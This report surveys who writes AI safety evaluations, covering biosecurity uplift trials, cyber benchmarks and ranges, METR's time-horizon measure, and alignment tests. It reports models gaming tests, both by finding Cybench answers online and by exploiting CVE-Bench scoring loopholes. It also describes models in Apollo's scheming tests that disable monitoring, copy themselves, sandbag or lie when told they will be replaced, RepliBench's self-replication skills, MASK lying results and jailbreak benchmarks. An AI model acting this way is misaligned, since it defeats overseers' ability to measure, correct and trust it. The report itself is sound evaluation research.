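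Some people also worked on more than one of these projects. Four of VCT's nine authors had previously worked on WMDP. Andrew Bo Liu worked on WMDP, ABC-Bench and the uplift study by Zhang and colleagues. This overlap helps keep standards consistent, but a mistaken idea about which missing skills hold attackers back could easily spread from one test to the next.

Companies have a larger role in writing tests of general biology. Benchling, which sells software to laboratories, made *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) from scientists' edits to published protocols. Such tests are not specifically about weapons, but developers may still use them, as they did LAB-Bench. The share of tests written by companies therefore depends on whether the count includes any biology test a developer might use or only those written with misuse in mind.

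Some of these tests are more public than others. Anyone can read the questions in WMDP and LAB-Bench. SecureBio has published papers explaining how VCT and ABC-Bench work, but it controls access to at least some of the material, so outsiders can't check every question. In the uplift study, the staff who collected the data could see the published answers to LAB-Bench but not the answers to SecureBio's tests.

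### Private tests made for developers

Developers also use tests that almost nobody outside can inspect. The Future of Life Institute listed several in a late 2025 comparison. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with long-form virology tasks that it credited to SecureBio, Deloitte and the scientific consultancy Signature Science. Faculty, a British AI company, contributed tasks in computational biology. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with unpublished questions from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on tacit laboratory knowledge. Government testers also keep private test sets, including one that CAISI uses to test biology safeguards.

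It can be unclear even who wrote these tests. Reed and colleagues credited the long-form virology tasks in the Claude Opus 4 report to SecureBio alone, while the later list credits three organisations. The tasks may have changed between the two models, or one of the lists may be incomplete. Neither list gives the terms of the work, such as who paid, who owns the questions and whether the developer could ask for changes.

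Reflection AI describes one such arrangement in more detail than most. It worked with a firm called Nemesys Insights on a scheme for marking plans that novices had written with a model's help. The firm's experts and two outside specialists chose 14 steps that a sound plan should contain and weighted them by importance. They left out some key steps so that the scheme would not itself become a guide. Reflection AI says the client can adjust the weights. This is normal in consulting, and nothing suggests that Reflection AI used it to improve its result, but it means a developer can have some control over the score even when outsiders write the test.

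Secrecy also makes the results hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether Deloitte's 33 questions on biological weapons tested factual recall or the very different abilities of reasoning and planning.

### Uplift studies on a computer

Early public uplift studies, including ones from RAND and OpenAI, mostly asked people to find information or write plans. Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a broader study in 2025 with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks. They name no outside funder, so the two organisations presumably paid for it.

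Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks, each using either language models or only the internet throughout. People in the model group could use several leading models at once. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

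Novices did much better with language models. On VCT, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. The headline figure, that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models, is an odds ratio. The underlying accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high.

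The one exception was a long virology exercise, on which the two groups did about equally well. The researchers had given both groups a scientific paper that covered much of the answer, so the models had less to add.

The models alone often beat the novices who were using them. The novices either did not know how to get the best answers or did not always trust good ones.

The written results come from only ten people, though they answered many questions. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which would make them better at prompting than a typical novice. Everyone also knew which condition they were in. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on VCT.

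### Uplift studies in the laboratory

Researchers at Active Site studied the question in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

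Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was measuring small volumes of liquid, and the others were growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

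That outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily produce. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people in the model group than in the internet group completed 21 of them. In an analysis designed after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as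 likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but not a very large benefit.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum represents the leading AI developers, who would presumably welcome a finding of little uplift. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the advance registration would have made it hard to change the main outcome measure unnoticed. Staff at several developers also helped with the design and operations. By the definitions used here, the trial is second-party evidence, though with unusually strong protection against interference.

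Luca Righetti of METR, one of the two senior authors, also co-wrote Reed and colleagues' study of model reports, so the same person can both run these trials and assess developers' reporting.

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller or shorter. Hong and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, UK AISI and a team led by Ethan Romero-Severson, and describe such studies as rare, limited to ten or fewer participants, confined to short tasks, or some combination of these.

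Reflection AI's trial, published in November 2026, returned to testing written plans. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference.

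Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros fit that conclusion, but the trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly. The trial is better evidence that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, but with 20 people even that evidence is weak.

### What a saturated test can still show

A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones. WMDP was already close to saturation in 2024, when an open-weight model with seven billion parameters scored 65.5% on its biology questions and a larger one scored 76.3%. Models can still improve on VCT, but the best score so far above the experts that a few more points would be hard to interpret. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Reflection AI found the five leading models within one percentage point of each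 other.

Hong and colleagues raise the more basic objection that these questions may be a poor guide to real laboratory work. Experts wrote them in technical language, and a novice might not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. A text answer also cannot supply manual skill or a trained eye. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Beam had the highest score of 13 models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet nine of the ten novices who used it scored zero on their plans.

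Question sets can be useful as an inexpensive way to rule models out. Li and colleagues argued that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, although doing well doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. This argument was stronger in 2024, because leading models now score too high for the test to rule them out.

The laboratory results also leave open the possibility that high scores are an early warning of abilities that novices cannot yet fully use but might be able to use later. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices got less out of the models than the models could provide, and people may become better at using them. Robots could also take over some of the manual work, as the small DNA assembly experiment suggests.

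Harder tests help for a while. The select-all format showed a difference between o1 and o3 that the easier version had not. Agent tasks are closer to real work than questions are, but they are saturating too. By November 2026, three open-weight models had succeeded in every attempt they completed at the DNA fragment task in ABC-Bench.

Laboratory trials provide the most direct evidence available, but they are slow. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The newest models its participants used were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which became available during the last three weeks of the study.

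## Who wrote the cyber tests?

University researchers wrote most of the widely used public tests of hacking, whereas nonprofits led most of the public biosecurity tests. Governments and specialist companies have built larger simulations, some covering whole computer networks, and keep much of this work private.

### From competition puzzles to real software

Many cyber benchmarks reuse puzzles from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which people attack a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret string called a flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these puzzles from four competitions. The model gets a description, some files and a command line, and succeeds if it produces the flag. All 27 researchers were at Stanford University, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the work.

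The competitions also supplied a measure of difficulty, the time the first human team took to solve each puzzle. The times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a puzzle that had taken people more than 11 minutes. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes Cybench as widely adopted by AI companies.

*NYU CTF Bench*, by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, uses 200 puzzles from a competition that students at New York University organise. The researchers all worked at the university or its Abu Dhabi campus.

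*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 40 critical flaws in real web applications, taken from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The model must achieve one of eight outcomes, such as logging in as an administrator without permission, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Twelve of the 16 researchers were at the University of Illinois, and the other four list no institution. The researchers thank the US government's AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, for helping to develop the benchmark. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences helped fund the work.

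*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds programs random input to find faults, had discovered all of them. The model reads a description of a flaw and writes an input to trigger it. The input counts if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. All six researchers were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded the work. Developers have reported CyberGym results for Claude, Kimi and GLM models.

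Four of the same researchers worked on a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, and the model has to find, demonstrate and repair each one.

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure how far a model can get from a crash toward a working attack. The test covers 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model can earn up to 16 capability flags for each. These flags are milestones rather than secret strings. The model earns the lowest by reaching the faulty code and the highest by running code of its own choosing. It receives the official fix for each flaw at the start, so the test provides little evidence of its ability to discover new ones.

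*ExploitGym* (2026) has more tasks, 898, covering V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. It takes some of its software flaws from CyberGym. Each task has a single pass-or-fail result, which depends partly on a language model's judgement. Lee and Brumley consider ExploitGym better for estimating how many flaws a model can exploit, and their own test better for finding where a model gets stuck.

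Two well-known public benchmarks came from outside universities. One is CTF-Archive, which CAISI made from 285 difficult challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed. The challenges apparently come from the collection that Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025) describe in *CTF Archive*. They built it so that students could keep practising after competitions, which usually last only a day or two. pwn.college's *CTF Archive* page invites anyone to contribute. CAISI therefore selected and packaged the tasks, while competition organisers wrote the original challenges.

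Meta, an AI developer, wrote CyberSecEval. Some of its tasks involve exploiting software flaws, and others involve prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to mislead it. The number of tasks differs between versions.

| Benchmark | Led by | Tasks | Source of the tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Stanford University | 40 | Four hacking competitions | Finding the flag |
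| NYU CTF Bench | New York University | 200 | One student-run competition | Finding the flag |
| CVE-Bench | University of Illinois | 40 | US vulnerability database | Achieving one of eight outcomes |
| CyberGym | University of California, Berkeley | 1,507 | Google's OSS-Fuzz | Crashing only the unrepaired version |
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon University | 41 | Past flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | Up to 16 milestones per flaw |
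| CTF-Archive | CAISI | 285 | Arizona State University platform | Completing the challenge |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Varies by version | Varies by version | Varies by test |

Universities led five of these seven benchmarks, but their work depended heavily on outside material, including Google's list of flaws and the puzzles that competition organisers published.

### Why universities could write these tests

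A program can mark most hacking tasks by checking whether the model's flag is correct, and a tester can run a model's input on the real software to see what happens. Biology has no equivalent short of laboratory work, so its tests mostly rely on questions that experts have to write and check.

Cyber researchers also start with a large supply of tasks. The Stanford group thanked the competition organisers for publishing their challenges with detailed solutions. OSS-Fuzz gave the Berkeley group most of what it needed, because it provides an input that triggers each flaw and confirms when the project has fixed it. CVE-Bench took more manual work, at five to 24 hours for each of its 40 flaws. The total of roughly 200 to 960 hours is realistic for a group of students.

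Cyber tests are also easier to publish. The Berkeley group included only flaws that developers had fixed at least three months earlier. The Stanford group acknowledged that attackers might use its software, but argued that similar tools were already public and that defenders would benefit. The WMDP researchers, by contrast, had to test for hazardous knowledge without putting it in their questions.

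Automatically scored tests can still contain mistakes. The Berkeley group used GPT-4.1 to write the descriptions of flaws and to filter out unclear ones. People checked 300 cases and found the filter 96% precise. A similar error rate across the whole benchmark would still mean about 60 poor tasks.

Realistic tests can also uncover previously unknown software flaws. The Berkeley group found 34 in current software while testing models and had to report them to the maintainers.

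The tests have become expensive to run. A full run of CVE-Bench cost less than $100 in 2025, and a full run of CyberGym cost about $3,000. On ExploitBench, testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, or about $25,000 for the 123 attempts in the main comparison. A university that can write a demanding test may therefore still need a developer's help, such as credits from Anthropic, to run it on the strongest models.

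### How a cyber range works

CTF puzzles usually test one skill at a time. An attack on an organisation can involve dozens of steps across many computers, and a model that can do each step on its own might still fail to complete the whole sequence. UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can do so. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes it as a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely.

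The network has about 20 computers in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. The model then works through a chain of weaknesses that the builders put there on purpose. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Testers give each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and usually ten attempts. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write. The score is the average number of steps completed. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, an attempt that used the whole allowance cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the allowance matters because models were still making progress when they used it up.

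An average may not show why a model stopped. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but be unable to sustain a long plan. AISI had a related problem with a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview didn't complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

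"The Last Ones" is also easier than a well-protected company network. It has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. A model that completes the range can probably attack a small, poorly defended network once it has access, but the result doesn't show whether it would succeed against a competent security team.

AISI has a separate set of 96 shorter tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. It sorts them by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to at least ten years in the field. It often reports results on 70 of them so it can compare new models with old ones. Only eight of those 70 are at the expert level, so scores at that level are less certain.

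### Irregular's private tests

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for developers. *Introducing Frontier AI Security* gives its former name, Pattern Labs, which appears in some older documents. Irregular writes most of its tasks itself and does not publish the full set. In some tasks the model must find and exploit a flaw, in some it must work without being detected, and in others it must reach a goal inside a simulated network. "The Last Ones" does not test whether a model can avoid detection.

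Each task belongs to one of five difficulty levels. The lowest, "Strawman", checks only that a model can follow simple instructions, while "Expert" tasks are meant to challenge top professionals. Irregular assigns the levels using its own scoring system, SOLVE, which the British government also uses, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The model usually succeeds by producing a hidden flag, as in a competition.

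Irregular's *Publications* page mentions 48 challenges in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the whole collection may be much larger. The page also describes CyScenarioBench, which Irregular introduced in December 2025 to test complete attacks instead of separate tasks. Later that month, Irregular reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on clearly defined tasks but had more trouble with multi-stage scenarios.

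Developers also write private tests. The Stanford group noted in 2024 that both UK AISI and OpenAI had CTF tests that other people could not easily run. So the common division into public tests from universities and private tests from governments and companies is broadly right, but it leaves out developers' own work and CAISI's public benchmark.

### When the answers are already online

Public tasks are vulnerable to contamination, which means that a model has access to the answers, for example because its training data includes published solutions. The Stanford group cites an example from the New York University project. A version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on puzzles from the 2022 competition final but scored zero on those from 2023, which came after its training data. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, so contamination is only one possible explanation.

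The Berkeley group tested for this by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but chance could explain the difference because there were only 142 newer flaws. None of the four models showed a statistically significant effect. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so researchers cannot repeat the comparison on a model whose training data runs into 2026.

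A model can also find the answer during the test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman at CAISI searched the agency's old test logs with an AI tool and found that models had looked up solutions to Cybench puzzles on the internet. They found this in only 0.3% of the Cybench logs, but they treat that figure as a minimum. There were three cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with the other models CAISI checked. In another incident, models found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file.

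In at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs from CVE-Bench, a model reached the required outcome without exploiting the intended flaw. The scoring program counted these attempts as successes, so a high score could come partly from exploiting the test itself.

CAISI used its own version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones. Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers, but they can still contain this kind of loophole, and outsiders are less likely to notice it. The benchmark's original developers have since closed several loopholes in the public version.

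ExploitBench instead uses a scoring program that changes secret values between rounds and requires the model to succeed in every round. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed value, and none earned credit for it. A model may still have learned general methods from published accounts of these flaws. Lee and Brumley accept this because human specialists learn the same way.

### Why testers keep needing harder tasks

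The best score in Cybench's first main comparison was 17.5%. By July 2026, CAISI listed both Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical" benchmarks. *CyberEvolver* (2026) traces the rise in the best published result on CVE-Bench from 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% in OpenAI's February 2026 report on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used the original version of the test, so loopholes may explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it, because models also improved rapidly on other cyber tests. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

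In November 2025, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had largely saturated the company's single-task tests, including those it rated as hard. No model had yet solved its new scenario tests. Irregular sells testing, so it has a commercial reason to argue that developers need new tests, but the government results support that argument.

Cyber ranges are also becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed it, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

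AISI's answer is to build ranges with monitoring and active defence. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends active defenders, but warns that they make tests much more complex and expensive. The cost will probably favour governments and well-funded companies over university groups.

Universities can still write difficult tests by choosing difficult software. In the same joint assessment, the most capable models reached the highest milestone on about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Two people wrote ExploitBench, and anyone can download it. They have published the full transcripts from the publicly available models they tested. Others can use the transcripts to check the results, but the transcripts could end up in the training data of later models.

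## Who wrote the autonomy and alignment tests?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote the best-known tests of how well AI models work on their own. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A wider mix of groups writes alignment tests, including nonprofits, AI developers, a security company and the British government. These groups often write tests together.

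### METR's tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined three sets of tasks. HCAST's tasks cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take people from about a minute to more than eight hours. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a training program run faster. The third set has 66 much shorter tasks, which are useful for measuring older models.

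By 2026 METR had expanded the collection to 228 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures the length of each task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

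*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

METR then gives the model tools and uses a small group of practice tasks to adjust the set-up. In the main test, the model attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the model earned credit by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

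### How the time horizon works

Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which it fits separately for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model generally has a higher α, while β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

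Suppose a model has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. On a 32-minute task, log₂(t) is 5, the right side is 1.2, and the chance of success is about 77%. On a 512-minute task, the chance is about 23%. Its 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes, so the reported horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

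### The latest estimates

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged the task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131.

AI progress then outpaced the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours about ten weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

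On 20 November, METR published a new version of its task collection that includes much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

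| Model | 50% time horizon | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | About 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

These figures come from different versions of the task collection, so the changes from one figure to the next are approximate. The overall increase is far too large for differences between versions to explain.

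METR also tested models' judgement in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few judgement tasks to show much about how quickly models are improving at this kind of work.

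### Is it a weakness to rely on METR?

METR writes or selects the tasks, recruits the people, runs the models and fits the curve. A mistake at any stage can therefore affect every figure that developers, journalists and forecasters take from METR. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) later warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to its modelling assumptions as models solved more of the tasks.

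The longest tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. The January collection had 31 long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new collection extends the range, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too.

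METR also can't test every model. When it last updated that page in May, it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. It prioritizes models whose results would inform an assessment of autonomy risks, so a model may be missing only because METR didn't have time to test it.

METR has published its analysis code and data, which lets outsiders check its calculations. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed results for 26 models. They found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their alternative curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

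*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a separate reanalysis, examined uncertainty in the human times. METR's calculation ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possible bias that outsiders can't test without more data.

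The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model. It is good enough for forecasting, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the figure for that model.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much a model's estimated time horizon can depend on the people it is compared with. It uses an alternative measure based on where the success curves of the model and the humans intersect. The number in the title is absurdly large because Claude Opus 4.5 had come so close to METR's human results. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same measure would give only 35.9 minutes. METR's standard measure is more stable, but it relies on many of the same human attempts.

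A more basic objection is that the tasks don't resemble most real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* credits METR with a useful common unit for comparing very different tasks and with finding a strikingly clear trend, but notes that a program can score every task in the original study. Developers can train models most effectively on such tasks, so the horizon may rise faster than general ability.

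METR has made similar points. Its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program can't score. The people it hires also know less about each task than an employee who knows the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for that employee. Models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

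METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure beyond software to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, although with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends in these areas but very different absolute horizons.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models' horizons on this internal work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The forecasts were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times higher.

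Naam's comparison does not directly contradict METR's measurements. The higher figures are extrapolations that convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, and some of the gap may come from that conversion. Staff also give AI tools work that depends on knowledge of the company. But a gap this wide is hard to dismiss. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Its *Research acceleration (2026)* examines where coding agents help its researchers and where the agents' performance remains uneven.

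The judgement tasks in the November update partly address these criticisms. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned what benchmarks show about real work, welcomed them but said researchers need to do much more. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a partial alternative. It combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on one group's tasks, but its scores have no everyday meaning, unlike hours of human work.

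### Self-replication and AI research

A model could have a long time horizon without being able to escape human control. UK AISI wrote RepliBench, which it released in April 2025, to test the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep the copy running. These include getting money and computing power, stealing model weights and installing a copy on another machine. The benchmark has 20 task families, and testers simulate the more dangerous steps.

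The best model in AISI's first comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Those results are now well over a year old, and later models are much better at long computer tasks, so they should not reassure anyone about current models. Doing well on the separate skills does not prove that a model could combine them outside a test.

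OpenAI wrote two of the best-known tests of how well AI models can do AI research. MLE-bench, from 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning systems. The model has to build a system for each competition, and testers compare its score with the human leaderboard. In PaperBench, from 2025, the model has to reproduce the main results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code.

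The researchers who wrote the 20 papers used in PaperBench helped OpenAI write the marking schemes, which break the work into 8,316 separate items. PaperBench is therefore partly a joint work, though people usually describe it as OpenAI's. Another language model does the marking.

In OpenAI's first PaperBench results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main comparison, at 21%, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 13%. OpenAI then tried a different set-up that stopped models from finishing early and encouraged them to work in steps. This raised o1's score to about 24% and lowered Claude's to about 16%, so which company's model ranked higher depended on the set-up OpenAI chose.

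Some organisations also run autonomy and alignment tests that others wrote. Google DeepMind ran tasks from METR's RE-Bench on Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess the model's ability to do AI research. Although METR wrote the test, the result was first-party evidence because Google DeepMind ran it on its own model.

### Tests of honesty, scheming and harmful requests

Some widely cited tests that people often group under alignment mainly test safeguards. One is HarmBench (2024), which the Center for AI Safety wrote with researchers at several universities and Microsoft. Testers use its 510 harmful behaviours to compare how well different automated attacks get past different models' refusals.

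Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, and UK AISI led the work on AgentHarm, also from 2024. AgentHarm gives an AI agent explicitly malicious jobs, such as fraud or harassment, that require using several tools in turn. Testers check whether the agent refuses, and whether an agent that has been tricked into complying can still finish the job. The second check matters because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but make it much less capable.

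MASK, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests honesty. Testers first ask the model neutral questions to find out what it appears to believe, then pressure it to say something else, for instance by asking it to act as a company's publicist. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the belief the model expressed earlier, so an honest mistake does not count. This separates honesty from knowledge, which many earlier tests confused.

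xAI ran both MASK and AgentHarm on Grok 4. It reported that the model was dishonest in 43% of MASK cases, and its safety framework set the acceptable limit at 50%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had written the test, but xAI ran it and decided how much lying was acceptable. The two sides were not complete strangers either. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped write MASK, has also advised xAI on safety.

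Apollo Research, a British evaluation company that began as a nonprofit project, wrote the best-known tests of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that a model's developers or users would not want. In six tests from December 2024, the model receives a goal and then finds information that creates a conflict, such as its developers' plan to replace it. The researchers check whether the model switches off monitoring, tries to copy itself elsewhere, deliberately underperforms or lies about what it has done.

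Several leading models did some of these things. Critics can fairly object that many of the prompts told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results are better evidence that models can scheme than that they tend to. Apollo saw some scheming without that instruction, but less often.

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI wrote more tests together. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. On these tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that the trained models more often recognised they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI supplied and trained the models, so this was much closer to joint research than to an outside audit.

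### How Petri moved between organisations

Anthropic designed Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a tool for producing alignment tests, so that researchers could try out an idea in minutes. A researcher describes a situation or a suspicion about the model being tested. An AI agent then explores it in a long conversation with the model, inventing users and tools as needed, and Petri scores and summarises the result.

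It is harder to say who wrote a Petri test than who wrote a fixed set of questions. Anthropic designed the tool, the researcher chooses the situation, and an AI agent writes most of the conversation. Two testers using Petri can therefore run quite different tests.

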